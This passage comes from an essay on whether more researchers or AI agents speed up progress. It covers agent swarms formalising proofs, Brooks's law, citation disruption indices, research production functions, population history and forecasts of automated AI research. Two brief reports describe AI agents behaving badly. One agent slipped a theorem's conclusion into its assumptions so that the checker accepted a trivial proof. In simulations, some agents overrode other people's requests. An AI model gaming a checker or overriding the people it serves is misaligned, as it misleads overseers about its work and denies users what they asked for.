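The classification of finite simple groups is a complete list of the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. Its proof takes up about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians. *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (Axiom Math, 2026) reports that the company's staff directed dozens of agents to formalise the whole proof in 24 days, in 43.1 million lines of Lean.

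People did more of the planning here than in the Fermat project. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, lists 31 contributors and shows the initial plan they gave the agents, which had 108 milestones and was based on 139 papers and books. People therefore did some of the work of dividing up the proof, and the 24 days may not include all of that work.

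The agents also had to do more than translate the published proof, although most of the argument was known in advance. Axiom found 34 notable places where the formal proof had to depart from the published one, besides many small errors. The most serious departure was in the Unbalanced Group Theorem, where the published argument had a fault and the team needed a different one. The project also produced a new theorem.

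Line counts exaggerate how much such teams achieve. Nie and colleagues' agents wrote a formal proof of the Odd Order Theorem, one part of the classification, that was about 15 times as long as an earlier one by people. The two proofs use different languages and libraries, but agents also tend to write many small lemmas that a person would have combined.

### Projects that nobody writes about

Companies mostly publish projects that worked. If a laboratory tries ten ambitious projects and describes only the two that succeed, readers see a success rate of 100 per cent instead of 20. Failures tend to be reported only when a later attempt succeeds. The early attempts on Fermat supplied about 7 per cent of the final proof's non-boilerplate lines, but the headline figures of 11 days and six billion tokens seem to exclude them. Those attempts are some of the best evidence about teams, because the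 goal stayed the same while the way of sharing work changed.

Each successful team also had an automatic checker and was reproducing something that already existed, either a proof or a familiar kind of program. Such work is close to Bostrom's description of what suits a collective, so these projects give little evidence of how well a thousand agents would choose a research question or write a novel.

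Even Lean checks only that a proof establishes a statement, not that the statement means what its author intended. Nie and colleagues describe a case where an agent put a theorem's conclusion among its assumptions, which made the proof trivial. The mistake was discovered only when a later proof needed the real theorem. In the Fermat project, an error of this kind in an intermediate statement could waste work but not make the final result wrong, because a separate program confirmed that the final statement was the right one.

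Disappointing results are easier to find where the checker is weaker or the agents' goals differ. For example, Anthropic's swarms of up to 80 agents all built bad games. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues (2026) simulated everyday tasks in which several people shared something, such as a computing budget or the money for a group food order. In all four settings, the group did worse when each person had their own agent than when one agent served everybody. Some teams stalled as they grew, and some agents overrode other people's requests. A designated leader and clear priorities helped when agents shared a budget. Making agents read their messages before placing a food order saved more of the failed orders than retrying did. These were simulations rather than real projects, but they included a comparison with a single agent, which the celebrated cases lack.

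## Evidence from science, software and population history

The AI projects lasted a few weeks each, whereas software archives, citation records and population history cover decades or millennia and include far more people than any experiment could recruit. But nobody assigned those people to groups at random. Popular software attracts programmers, promising fields attract scientists, and fertile land feeds more people, so a group's size may be a result of its success as well as a cause.

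### Brooks's law

Fred Brooks managed the development of OS/360, a huge IBM operating system that ran late. In *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) he concluded that "adding manpower to a late software project makes it later". One reason is that more pairs of people have to keep each other informed. Newcomers also need training from people who would otherwise be programming, and somebody has to divide the work again.

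Brooks's example is a job of 12 person-months. Three people have four months to do it and should reach a milestone each month, but they take two months to reach the first. If only this first part was harder than expected, nine person-months of work remain with two months to go, so the manager hires two more people. One of the original three spends the third month training them, which leaves two people working. At the end of that month, seven person-months of work remain for five people to do in one month.

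The deadline can no longer be met. On these figures alone, the team of five would finish after 4.4 months and the original three after five months, so hiring would still have helped a little. Brooks added that redividing the work among five people instead of three wastes some finished work and lengthens testing. If this adds more than three person-months of work, the team of five finishes later than the original three would have.

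Brooks called his law an outrageous oversimplification, and it applies best when a project is late and has little time left to make up for the time spent on training. If the same three people had two years of work left, hiring two more would bring the finish forward by about eight months, even if adding them used up just as much working time.

Later researchers turned to open source projects, whose archives record every change to the code. According to *Analysing Time-Stamped Co-Editing Networks in Software Development Teams using git2net* (2019), Scholtes and colleagues examined 58 major projects with more than 30,000 developers and found that output per developer fell strongly as teams grew. The fall was related to how much more developers edited each other's code as teams grew, which suggests that coordination was part of the cause.

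Other researchers found the opposite. Sornette, Maillart and Ghezzi (2014) estimated that output grows as the number of contributors raised to the power 4/3, so doubling the contributors multiplies output by about 2.5. *Aristotle vs. Ringelmann* (2016) also argues that the output of open source teams grows faster than their size. *Revisiting Aristotle vs. Ringelmann* (2024) describes a study in which this advantage weakened once teams had more than ten members.

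Part of the disagreement may come from who counts as a member. *Aristotle vs. Ringelmann* notes that a core team can write up to 90 per cent of a project's code, while many others contribute once and leave. If five core developers produce 180 units each and 50 visitors then add two units each, average output falls from 180 to about 18, although nobody has slowed down. The opposite bias is also possible. If a coming release attracts more people and also makes each of them work harder, it will look as though having more contributors makes each one more productive.

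*Big Data = Big Insights?* (Gote and colleagues, 2022) tried several measures of productivity on a very large set of GitHub projects. Individual productivity fell with team size on all of them, according to *Oops!... I did it again* (2025). Diminishing returns therefore seem the safer assumption. But a falling average is a much weaker finding than Brooks's law. If output per person in a team of $n$ people shrinks as $n^{-0.3}$, the team's total output still grows as $n^{0.7}$, and the project gets done sooner.

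### Small teams and disruptive papers

In science the best-known dispute concerns the kind of work that teams of different sizes do. Wu, Wang and Evans (2017), in *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It*, analysed more than 50 million papers, patents and software projects, and published an expanded version in *Nature* in 2019. They scored each work with the disruption index, which is based on what later authors cite. For a given paper, let $N_F$ be the number of later papers that cite it but none of its references, $N_B$ the number that cite it along with at least one of its references, and $N_R$ the number that cite at least one of the references but not the paper. Then

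$$DI=\frac{N_F-N_B}{N_F+N_B+N_R}.$$

The index is 1 if later authors cite the paper and never the work it built on, and −1 if they always cite the two together. Wu and colleagues illustrate it with two famous physics papers that had similar numbers of citations. Most later authors who cited the paper that introduced self-organised criticality did not cite its references. The Nobel-winning paper that reported making a Bose–Einstein condensate confirmed an old prediction, so later authors nearly always cited it together with earlier work.

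Solo authors were as likely as teams of five to write a paper among the 5 per cent most cited, but 72 per cent more likely to write one among the 5 per cent most disruptive. Small teams drew on older and less popular work, and their papers took longer to attract attention. Nearly two-thirds of the effect of team size on disruption remained when Wu and colleagues compared the same scientists in teams of different sizes and controlled for the subject of each paper, so differences between scientists explain at most part of it.

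Teams of ten were 50 per cent more likely than single authors to write a highly cited paper. But if every author spent the same amount of time on a paper regardless of team size, ten people working alone would write nearly seven times as many highly cited papers as the same ten working together. The real difference is smaller because members of large teams usually spend only part of their time on each paper. Some experiments also require a large team.

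Critics have focused on the disruption index itself. Suppose that a later paper citing yours has a 5 per cent chance of also citing each of your references. If you list five references, 77 per cent of the later papers cite none of them, but if you list 30, only 21 per cent do. A longer reference list therefore makes the same work look less disruptive. Larger teams write longer lists, and both teams and lists have grown over time. *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* (Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli, 2024) found that the negative relationship between disruption and team size was remarkably small and turned positive from eight coauthors upwards.

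Lin, Li and Wu (2025), in *Team Size and Its Negative Impact on the Disruption Index*, replied that a positive effect appears when critics count citations for only five years, which is too short because small teams' papers gather citations slowly. They used the critics' statistical model and found that the effect was negative again once the window reached ten years.

Leibel and Bornmann (2025), in *Introducing multiverse analysis to bibliometrics*, ran every combination of the disputed choices. Of the 60 models they considered equally defensible, 58 showed a significant negative effect of team size on disruption, and none showed a significant positive one. But the effect was tiny. In the average model, going from two authors to seven lowered the disruption score by about 5 per cent of a standard deviation. Who wrote the paper mattered far more than team size, since the difference between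 a typical author and one at the edge of the most disruptive tenth was 30 per cent of a standard deviation.

Huang and Xie (2026) go further in the most recent challenge, *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive*. They deleted references at random from larger teams' papers until the lists were as short as those of solo authors. The index then rose with team size, whether they counted citations for two years or thirty. They also proposed a new index that compares a paper with one of its references at a time and averages the results. The new index rose from 0.19 for solo authors to 0.25 for teams of ten or more. In six sets of celebrated papers, such as Nobel Prize winners, it ranked a celebrated paper above an ordinary one 94 to 98 per cent of the time, compared with 26 to 79 per cent for the old index.

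This shows that the length of the reference list distorts the old index badly. The new index may have a different problem, because its score rises with the number of citations a paper receives. Suppose 100 later papers cite one of your references, and 5 per cent of the papers citing yours also cite that reference. If 20 papers cite yours, the score is 0.15. If 1,000 do, it is 0.86, although later authors are just as likely to bypass the reference in both cases. Prize-winning papers have many citations, and papers by large teams do too, on average. Huang and Xie checked that the number of references cannot explain how well their index picks out prize winners, but the number of citations might explain it.

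Funders should not choose team sizes based on either result. Whether the effect is positive or negative depends on the index, it is very small on the standard index, and none of these studies assigned scientists to teams.

### The research production function

Economists describe whole fields or countries with a research production function, which relates the rate of progress to the number of researchers. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, set out the usual version, which comes from the economist Charles Jones:

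$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt}=\theta\,N^{\lambda}A^{-\beta}.$$

$A$ is the level of technology, so the left-hand side is its growth rate. $N$ is the number of researchers and $\theta$ is a constant. The last term represents ideas getting harder to find. If $\beta$ is above zero, progress slows as technology advances, unless research effort grows. $\lambda$ is the parallelisation exponent. If it is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is lower, the gain is smaller because researchers interfere with each other, for example by making the same discovery twice, which economists call stepping on toes. $\lambda$ corresponds to what is called the marginal return on extra researchers when discussing other kinds of thinking.

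Speed escapes this penalty. A researcher who works $s$ times as fast, with equipment that keeps up, does $s$ years of research in one year. So $N$ researchers make progress as fast as one researcher at $N^{\lambda}$ times the speed. With $\lambda=0.4$, a thousand researchers are worth

$$1{,}000^{0.4}\approx 16,$$

or one researcher at 16 times normal speed. The table gives the equivalent speed for other values.

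| λ | 10 researchers | 100 researchers | 1,000 researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.6 | 2.5 | 4 |
| 0.4 | 2.5 | 6.3 | 16 |
| 0.7 | 5 | 25 | 126 |
| 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |

All this assumes that the formula holds that far, which is doubtful. Nobody has observed a field grow a thousandfold while everything else stayed the same. Treating the exponent as constant is also a mathematical convenience. Under Amdahl's law, for example, an exponent measured on small teams would be badly wrong for large ones.

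*Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) lists earlier estimates of $\lambda$ from 0.10 to 0.85, most of them below 0.5. Many come from comparing research effort with patents. Porter and Stern, for instance, compared the number of researchers in different rich countries with the patents those countries produced. Erdil and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of many studies, which found strongly diminishing returns, with an average estimate of about 0.2. The estimates were higher when researchers measured effort by labour, and there were signs that journals had favoured some results over others.

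With an exponent of 0.2, a thousand researchers would achieve only as much as one researcher working four times as fast. There are good reasons to doubt such a low figure. Patents are a poor measure of progress, since many are worthless and changes in the law can suddenly alter their number. Inaccurate measures of research effort usually make the estimate too low. When effort is measured in money, part of a doubled budget may go to higher wages for the same scientists.

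Even a perfect estimate of $\lambda$ would combine several effects. When a country doubles its researchers, the new ones may be less talented than the existing ones, which lowers $\lambda$ even if nobody duplicates anyone's work. A laboratory that copies its best AI researcher would avoid that loss, but the copies might duplicate more of each other's work. These figures therefore probably need adjustment before they are applied to AI, though forecasters still need some value. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses 0.4 in one calculation for software research and 0.14 in the next.

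### Crowding or harder problems

Progress per researcher has fallen. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) presents figures from several industries, products and firms. Its best-known case is Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a computer chip. Keeping up that pace now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

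Two very different histories would produce this figure and the same growth in chips, so the figure alone does not measure how badly research scales. If $\lambda$ is 1, the researchers did not get in each other's way at all, and the problems became 18 times as hard. If $\lambda$ is 0.4, the larger workforce was worth only $18^{0.4}$, or about 3.2, times as much as the original one, and the problems became 3.2 times as hard.

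More data of the same kind would not help. When technology and research effort both grow at steady rates, the production function fixes only the ratio

$$\frac{\lambda}{\beta}=\frac{\text{growth rate of technology}}{\text{growth rate of research effort}}.$$

From 1948 to 2014, American productivity (the part of economic output that extra labour and capital do not explain) grew by 1.41 per cent a year, and research effort grew by 5.15 per cent. The ratio of the two growth rates, about 0.27, fits $\lambda=1$ with $\beta=3.7$ and $\lambda=0.4$ with $\beta=1.5$ equally well.

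Erdil and colleagues tried to separate the two using the small fluctuations around these trends. The two series have a correlation of 0.974, so 67 years of data carry about as much information for this purpose as three independent observations. Their best estimate of $\lambda$ was 1.33, which taken literally would mean that researchers help each other. But its standard error was over 0.8, so they could not rule out zero, which would mean that the number of researchers has no effect. They concluded that these data give only weak evidence that research effort, as Bloom and colleagues measured it, drives American productivity at all.

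The distinction between harder problems and crowding matters a great deal when choosing between more researchers and faster ones, because harder problems slow both equally while crowding slows only the larger group. The best-documented fact about research productivity is therefore almost no help in making that choice.

A sudden change in the number of researchers would be more informative, because the stock of existing ideas cannot change as quickly. If a field doubled in size at the start of a year and its problems stayed equally hard, the change in its rate of progress that year would reveal $\lambda$. Governments have expanded research abruptly in wartime, but they usually changed its goals, budgets and secrecy rules at the same time.

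### One Einstein per generation

In the discussion of *Superintelligence 5*, the commenter Phil Goetz raised a cruder version of the same puzzle. He pointed out that Europe had fewer than 200 million people in 1700 and still produced Newton, and that ancient Athens had perhaps a few hundred intellectuals and produced Aristotle. The world now has at least a thousand times as many trained composers as eighteenth-century Vienna, but not a thousand Mozarts. Goetz concluded that there seems to be one Einstein per generation, whatever the population. If so, Bostrom's MegaEarth would have far fewer than the 700,000 living Newtons and Einsteins he supposes.

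Goetz also used four lists of important advances to estimate that advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000, while the number of scientists probably grew by about the same factor. He attributed the decline to how science is organised. Scientists can read only so many papers, and they tend to read authors whom others already cite, so most new work goes unnoticed.

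Other commenters replied that earlier scientists had taken the easy discoveries. One who had worked on graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, gave it as an example. The first experiment, which won a Nobel Prize, took little more than making a sheet and attaching a few wires. Within years, a publishable experiment meant stacking two flawless sheets with another material between them, placing wires at exact points, and then destroying the surface underneath. Another commenter suggested that a discovery like general relativity can be made only once.

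The examples are also biased against the present. People remember Athens because Aristotle lived there, and forget the many cities of the same size that produced nobody of note. A historian listing the great advances of each century may pick about the same number for every century, which would make the number of advances look constant even if it had changed.

If ability follows a normal distribution, the most able of a billion people is only about 0.4 standard deviations above the most able of a hundred million, so statistics alone would make the top of a larger population look unimpressive. The larger population should have about ten times as many people at any given high level, but they share the fame, which may be why none of them is called the new Newton.

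As one participant admitted, each explanation fits the facts and seems obvious to somebody. But if the number of scientists made no difference, as Goetz's version implies, the world could go back to the few it had in 1700 and lose nothing, which is implausible.

### Twelve thousand years of population growth

Michael Kremer looked at the same question over a much longer period in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993). He assumed that every person is equally likely to invent something and that everyone can use every invention, so technology improves faster when there are more people. He also assumed that before modern times, better technology mostly made populations larger, not richer. Together, these assumptions imply that the larger the world's population was, the faster it should have grown.

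Between 10,000 BC and 1800, the human population's growth rate rose along with its size. About 4 million people were alive in 10,000 BC, and their number grew by roughly 0.0045 per cent a year over the next 5,000 years. By 1750 there were about 720 million people, 180 times as many, and over the next 50 years the annual growth rate was about 0.45 per cent, 100 times as high.

These figures can be put into the research production function, with the whole population as researchers. Suppose that food output on a fixed amount of land is proportional to $A P^{1-\alpha}$, where $P$ is the population and $\alpha$ measures how much crowding the land lowers output per person. If food per person stays constant, $A$ must be proportional to $P^{\alpha}$, and the population's growth rate is then proportional to

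$$P^{\lambda-\alpha\beta}.$$

The exponent has to be about 0.89 for a 180-fold increase in population to make growth 100 times as fast. If ideas became harder to find at all, $\lambda$ must have been even higher. These values are far above the estimates from patents.

The comparison is rough, since the ancient population figures are educated guesses. Writing, cities and long-distance trade also appeared during those millennia, and they helped people build on each other's ideas in a way that Kremer's simple model leaves out. Still, crowding would plausibly be milder here, because potters in China and farmers in Peru were not competing to solve the same problem, while a thousand researchers on one project may well be.

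Kremer's second test comes closer to an experiment. Rising seas at the end of the last ice age separated the Old World, the Americas, Australia and Tasmania from each other. If these regions started with similar technology, the larger ones should have had more people, and so more inventions. By 1500, the Old World had about five people per square kilometre, the Americas about 0.4 and Australia about 0.03. The Old World also had the most advanced technology and Tasmania the simplest. Flinders Island, which is smaller still, had lost its entire population thousands of years earlier.

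Kremer's theory predicts this order, except that Tasmania may have been as densely populated as Australia. But there are only a few regions, and they differed in many ways besides size. In *Guns, Germs, and Steel*, Jared Diamond argues that one of the main reasons for Eurasia's lead was its many plants and animals suitable for farming. More data from the same few regions can't separate the effect of those species from the effect of the number of inventors.

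### Toolkits in Oceania

Aboriginal Tasmanians seem to have lost technology. Archaeologists have found that they once made bone tools and ate fish, and later stopped doing both. In 2004 the anthropologist Joseph Henrich proposed that a population of a few thousand was too small to preserve difficult skills.

In Henrich's model, everyone in a new generation tries to copy the most skilled person of the last. Most fall short by some amount $a$, but their results vary, with a spread of $b$, and a lucky few do better than their teacher. In a group of $N$ people, average skill changes in each generation by

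$$\Delta z=-a+b\,(0.577+\ln N).$$

As in best-of-$N$ sampling, the logarithm appears because the best of many attempts improves slowly as attempts are added. Skill stays level when $N=e^{a/b-0.577}$, which is about 620 people if $a/b$ is 7 and about 1,700 if it is 8. A skill that is slightly harder to copy therefore needs a much larger population to maintain it.

In this model, a larger population helps mainly by preserving knowledge rather than by solving problems sooner. Knowledge needs preserving because people copy each other imperfectly and live short lives. AI agents that can copy a file exactly would not need a large population to preserve its contents, though they might still need one to improve it.

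Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd tested the idea in 2010 on ten island societies in Oceania, where the sea separates populations fairly clearly. They counted the kinds of fishing tool each society used around the time of European contact. Malekula, with about 1,100 people, had 13 kinds, and Hawaii, with about 275,000, had 71. Fitting a straight line to the logarithms of population and number of tool kinds gives an exponent of about 0.27, so doubling the population was associated with about 21 per cent more kinds of tool. Leaving out Hawaii does not lower the slope. Larger populations also had more complicated tools. But ten societies is a small sample, and there were clear exceptions. Yap had 43 kinds with about 4,800 people, while the Trobriand Islands had 19 with about 8,000.

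*Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (2016), by Krist Vaesen and colleagues, is a rejection of the whole argument. They objected that Henrich's model depends on people finding and copying the best expert, whereas much learning in small societies is from parents. Most studies of hunter-gatherers had found no link between population and toolkits, and in some the risk of food shortages predicted toolkits better than population did. Vaesen and colleagues also thought archaeologists' estimates of ancient populations were too unreliable to test the theory.

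Henrich, Kline, Boyd and others replied that the theory concerns the number of people who share ideas, which may be much larger than one named group. Hunter-gatherer bands trade, marry and learn across their borders, so counting one band's members would miss most of the relevant population. They also argued that the models do not need everyone to copy the best expert. The point about borders is fair, and it explains why islands gave clearer results. But it also makes the theory harder to refute, because anyone can explain away a small group with many tools by supposing it had more neighbours.

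Maxime Derex and colleagues avoided the problem of borders with an experiment published in 2013. Players in groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16 watched demonstrations of how to make a simple arrowhead and a complicated fishing net in a computer game. In each round they chose which to make, and they could learn from what others in their group had made. Larger groups were more likely to keep both skills, lost less of what they had seen, and improved on it more often. An earlier experiment by Christine Caldwell and Ailsa Millen, in which people made paper aeroplanes, had found no benefit from larger groups, perhaps because a paper aeroplane is simple enough for a few people to remember how to make.

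The result supports Henrich's mechanism, because the researchers set the group sizes themselves. But 16 players also make eight times as many attempts as two in the same number of rounds. The experiment did not test whether a pair with eight times as many rounds would have done as well.

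## Forecasting models of automated research

Forecasters use estimates from human research to predict what will happen when AI systems do AI research. Better AI could mean more researchers, faster ones or more capable ones, and all three could help produce even better AI. Forecasters have to convert gains in number, speed and ability into one rate of progress, and the result depends heavily on how they do so.

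### Yudkowsky and Hanson

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, started from the statistician I. J. Good's idea that a machine better than people at designing machines could design an even better one, and so on. How far this goes depends on the return on each improvement. If each improvement lets an AI find another worth 0.9 times as much, a first improvement worth one unit leads to total gains of no more than ten units. If each one is instead worth 1.1 times as much as the last, the gains keep getting larger.

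Yudkowsky looked for evidence about this return in brain size, speed and population. Human brains are about four times the size of chimpanzees'. Evolution can change the size of an organ quickly, so if a bigger ape brain had been enough, humans would probably have appeared much sooner. Most of the difference must therefore lie in how the brain works. But if better wiring had only allowed the same thinking with less tissue, brains would have shrunk, because they use about a fifth of the body's energy. Brains grew instead, so better wiring must have made extra tissue more valuable. This suggests that better algorithms can raise the return on hardware, though Yudkowsky conceded that the argument does not quantify that return.

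Yudkowsky pointed out that many discoveries have to wait for earlier ones. Most laboratories close at night, which suggests that they are limited by how fast their researchers think rather than by their equipment. Telescopes and particle accelerators, however, are fully booked, so the researchers who use them would gain little from thinking twice as fast.

Yudkowsky's example of the effect of population is a 1999 chess game in which Garry Kasparov played more than 50,000 people, who voted on their moves. The crowd played far better than its best members could alone, but Kasparov won. Yudkowsky thought the crowd was held back because people can't copy skills or trains of thought to each other. The game is weak evidence, as Yudkowsky later acknowledged, because Kasparov had been reading the crowd's online discussions.

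Yudkowsky also thought that science gains far more from an extra decade than from extra scientists. One possible reason is that each discovery depends on a long series of earlier ones, which would limit AI researchers too. Another, which Yudkowsky favoured, is slow schooling, bureaucracy and badly directed funding, much of which an AI that spreads onto more hardware may avoid. But slow progress despite growing numbers of scientists is consistent with both explanations.

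The economist Robin Hanson expects a more gradual change. In Yudkowsky's account of this view, no single AI contributes more than a tiny part of the world's progress. Growth speeds up as AI labour becomes cheaper, until the world economy takes between a month and a year to double. Hanson asks why people would lack any advantage claimed for AI, and why AIs would escape any obstacle that people face. Copying is a good answer to the first question, since a laboratory can duplicate its best agent at once. But teams of agents still repeat each other's mistakes and lose time coordinating, which supports the doubt behind his second question.

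### Three companies

Greenblatt and Lifland's 2025 blog post *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* compares three imaginary AI companies with the same total computing power.

| Company | Working time | Staff | Ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| SlowCorp | 1 week | 800 | All about median |
| NormalCorp | 1 year | 4,000 | The usual mix |
| AutomatedCorp | 50 years | 200,000 | All world-class |

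AutomatedCorp is a hypothetical company whose AI researchers think 50 times as fast as people. Greenblatt and Lifland guess that NormalCorp could match SlowCorp's total progress in a tenth of SlowCorp's time or less. Since the step from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp is at least as large as the step from SlowCorp to NormalCorp, they infer that AutomatedCorp would progress at least ten times as fast as NormalCorp. Their best guess is 20 times.

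They allow for crowding by assuming a parallelisation exponent of 0.7 between 800 and 4,000 people but only 0.3 between 4,000 and 200,000. A fivefold increase in staff multiplies progress by $5^{0.7}$, or 3.1, and a further 50-fold increase multiplies it by $50^{0.3}$, or 3.2. The best guess of 20 is well below the 50-fold increase in thinking speed alone, so they must expect limited computing power to slow AutomatedCorp considerably.

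If the tree of dependent experiments is deep and narrow, slowing researchers down may delay research greatly even though speeding them up would help little. Suppose each round of research takes six days of thinking and coding, followed by a 12-day experiment whose result the next round needs. Researchers who think 50 times as slowly need 312 days per round instead of 18, so their research takes about 17 times as long. Researchers who think 50 times as fast still need just over 12 days per round, so their research goes only 1.5 times as fast, however many of them there are.

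Greenblatt and Lifland ask the reader to imagine aliens who think 50 times as slowly as people, and who could also doubt, wrongly, that thinking faster would help much. But the aliens have more to gain than we do, because in this example thinking takes up 96 per cent of their time and only a third of ours. The speed-up depends on how much of each round researchers now spend waiting for experiments. If they wait 12 days in 18, thinking 50 times as fast would make research 1.5 times as fast. If they wait one day in 18, it would make research 13 times as fast. Researchers with time to spare might also find ways to shorten the experiments. Cutting them from 12 days to six would raise the speed-up from 1.5 to 2.9.

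Another objection is that companies already balance their spending on staff and computing, so a large increase in one alone would achieve little. Similarly, a hundred times more water would hardly improve a farmer's wheat crop, even though a hundred times less would destroy most of it. Greenblatt and Lifland reply that AI research has kept working while its computing power grew more than ten-million-fold in 12 years. This shows the balance can shift a long way, but the number of experiments near the size of the largest models has not grown nearly as much, and those may be the ones that matter.

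### Forethought's r

The research organisation Forethought summarises the feedback loop in one number, $r$. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argued that the loop might be strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, then estimated how fast progress could become. Leaving out constants, their model is

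$$\frac{dS}{dt}=\left(L^{\alpha}C^{1-\alpha}\right)^{\lambda}S^{1-\beta},\qquad L=S.$$

$S$ is the quality of AI software, $L$ is the amount of thinking that goes into research, and $C$ is the computing power for experiments, which stays fixed. $\alpha$ is the share of progress that comes from thinking rather than experiments, while $\lambda$ (crowding) and $\beta$ (ideas getting harder to find) work as in the research production function. Since AI does the research, better software supplies more thinking. The growth rate of $S$ is then proportional to $S^{\lambda\alpha-\beta}$, so progress accelerates if

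$$r=\frac{\lambda\alpha}{\beta}>1.$$

Davidson and Houlden's central values are 0.5 for $\alpha$, 0.6 for $\lambda$ and 0.25 for $\beta$, which give an $r$ of 1.2. If more crowding reduced $\lambda$ to 0.4 and nothing else changed, $r$ would be 0.8 and progress would slow.

But they do not calculate $r$ from its parts. They estimate it from how many times software quality doubles when total research effort doubles. As with the American productivity data, this gives only a ratio, so a lower $\lambda$ has to come with a lower $\beta$ and leaves $r$ unchanged. Crowding then affects how quickly progress speeds up or slows down. Each doubling of software takes

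$$2^{\lambda\alpha(1/r-1)}$$

times as long as the one before. With the central values, each doubling takes 3.4 per cent less time than the last. With $\lambda=0.4$ and the same $r$, it takes 2.3 per cent less.

Crowding also reduces the initial jump when AI takes over research. Davidson and Houlden imagine replacing each researcher with 30 equally capable AIs that think 30 times as fast. In one of their calculations, the extra numbers multiply progress by $30^{0.3}$, or 2.8, and the extra speed multiplies it by $30^{0.5}$, or 5.5, for a combined factor of about 15. By the same formulas, the same amount of thinking per day would make progress 7.7 times as fast if it came from 900 AIs at normal speed, and 30 times as fast if it came from one AI at 900 times normal speed. After considering other methods, Davidson and Houlden used 8 as their central estimate for the initial jump, with a range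 from 2 to 32.

Davidson and Houlden began their estimate of $r$ with research on computer vision, where the efficiency of training doubled about 1.4 times for each doubling of researchers. They raised this to 2.8 because more efficient training also produces more capable models, and then to 4 to include improvements made after the main training. They lowered it to 3 because computing power for experiments would stop growing, to 1.7 because researchers could no longer find easy improvements on ever larger hardware, and to 1.2 because returns tend to get worse over time. The three reductions make the difference between strong acceleration and hardly any, and they involve a lot of guesswork. The final range for $r$ is 0.4 to 3.6.

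Davidson and Houlden's simulations gave about a 60 per cent chance that AI research would achieve at least three years of progress in one year, and about a 20 per cent chance of at least ten. They call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and don't put much faith in the specific numbers. They also say they know of no good evidence for the value of $\lambda$.

### Can numbers replace ability?

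Once the loop is running, Davidson and Houlden count every improvement in AI as an increase in the number of copies. If a more capable model speeds up research as much as doubling the number of copies would, they count it as a doubling. One objection is that no number of average researchers can do what a far better one can. A mind that had read and understood the whole internet might also easily make many discoveries that look almost impossible to everyone else. In that case, the rate at which people run out of ideas is weak evidence of how soon such a mind would.

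Davidson replies by building the comparison from small steps. Suppose that a group of researchers one standard deviation better than average achieves as much as a group of average researchers three times its size, and that this makes progress 1.5 times as fast. If each further standard deviation has the same effect, six of them make progress about 11 times as fast. The model treats this as having 729 times as many researchers, although that many average researchers might never progress that fast. Davidson accepts that this conversion is unrealistic, as is the assumption that extra copies keep helping without limit, but hopes that the two errors roughly cancel.

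This is a reasonable way to use measurements from the human range, but small errors compound over many steps beyond it. If each step were worth 1.3 instead of 1.5, six steps would make progress only 4.8 times as fast; at 1.7, progress would be 24 times as fast. Davidson's central values imply that training a model with ten times as much effective compute makes research four times as fast. A separate calculation, based partly on a survey of AI researchers, gave 2.2 times. After three such increases in compute, research would be 64 times as fast by the first estimate and about 11 times as fast by the second.

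In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that greater numbers cannot always replace ability. If they could, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli considers that implausible. The paper distinguishes two kinds of progress. Greater efficiency lets the same chips do more of the research tasks AI can already do, much like adding researchers. Greater capability increases the share of research tasks AI can do at all.

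Tasks that still need people limit what extra AI agents can add. If $a$ is the share of tasks that AI can do and $\sigma$ measures how easily one task can substitute for another, an unlimited amount of AI labour can multiply research output by at most

$$(1-a)^{-1/(1-\sigma)}.$$

With Tadepalli's value of 0.61 for $\sigma$, the limit is about 6 when AI can do half the tasks and about 370 when it can do nine-tenths. But greater capability without greater efficiency spreads the same computing power over more tasks, so progress keeps accelerating only if both improve fast enough.

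Tadepalli estimates a return like $r$ for each kind of progress, and both returns must exceed 1 for progress to keep accelerating. The central estimate is 3.45 for capability but only 1.07 for efficiency, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency. Progress kept accelerating in 49 per cent of simulations, and efficiency had the lower return in 80 per cent. This would mean that AI research is more likely to run short of automated researchers than of tasks they can do. However, the result depends on leaving out the computing power needed for experiments. If experiments were the bottleneck, neither kind of progress would help as much.

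The AI Futures Project, which wrote AI 2027, also separates coding ability from "research taste", which includes judging what experiments are worth running. According to Davidson and Houlden, AI 2027's analysis gives a speed-up of about 5 times for AIs that match the best people at coding but not at taste, and 417 times for those that match the best human researchers. Both kinds of AI run as many fast copies, so most of the difference comes from better judgement. By this estimate, a laboratory with plenty of AI coders should try to improve their taste before adding more.

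The project's later AI Futures Model keeps this distinction. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, describes a model without it in *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). METR warns that the AI Futures Model is extremely sensitive to whether the length of tasks that AI can do grows faster than exponentially. Changing that assumption can move the arrival of an automated coder from 2028 to 2049. How well parallel coders work together matters less to a forecast when their arrival date is uncertain by two decades.

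### A ceiling on parallel work

In models with a constant $\lambda$, a tenfold increase in researchers speeds up progress by the same factor whether a laboratory starts with ten or ten million. Trammell thinks this can't be right. A factory with twice the workers, machines and materials can at least make twice as many of the same things, but a second research team that repeats the first one's discovery adds almost nothing.

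Trammell therefore adds what he calls parallelisation technology, meaning the tools and methods that let researchers divide work, coordinate and combine results. Anthropic's agent teams are one example. If $N$ is the raw amount of research effort and $M$ is the most that current parallelisation technology can absorb, the effective amount is

$$E=\min(N,M).$$

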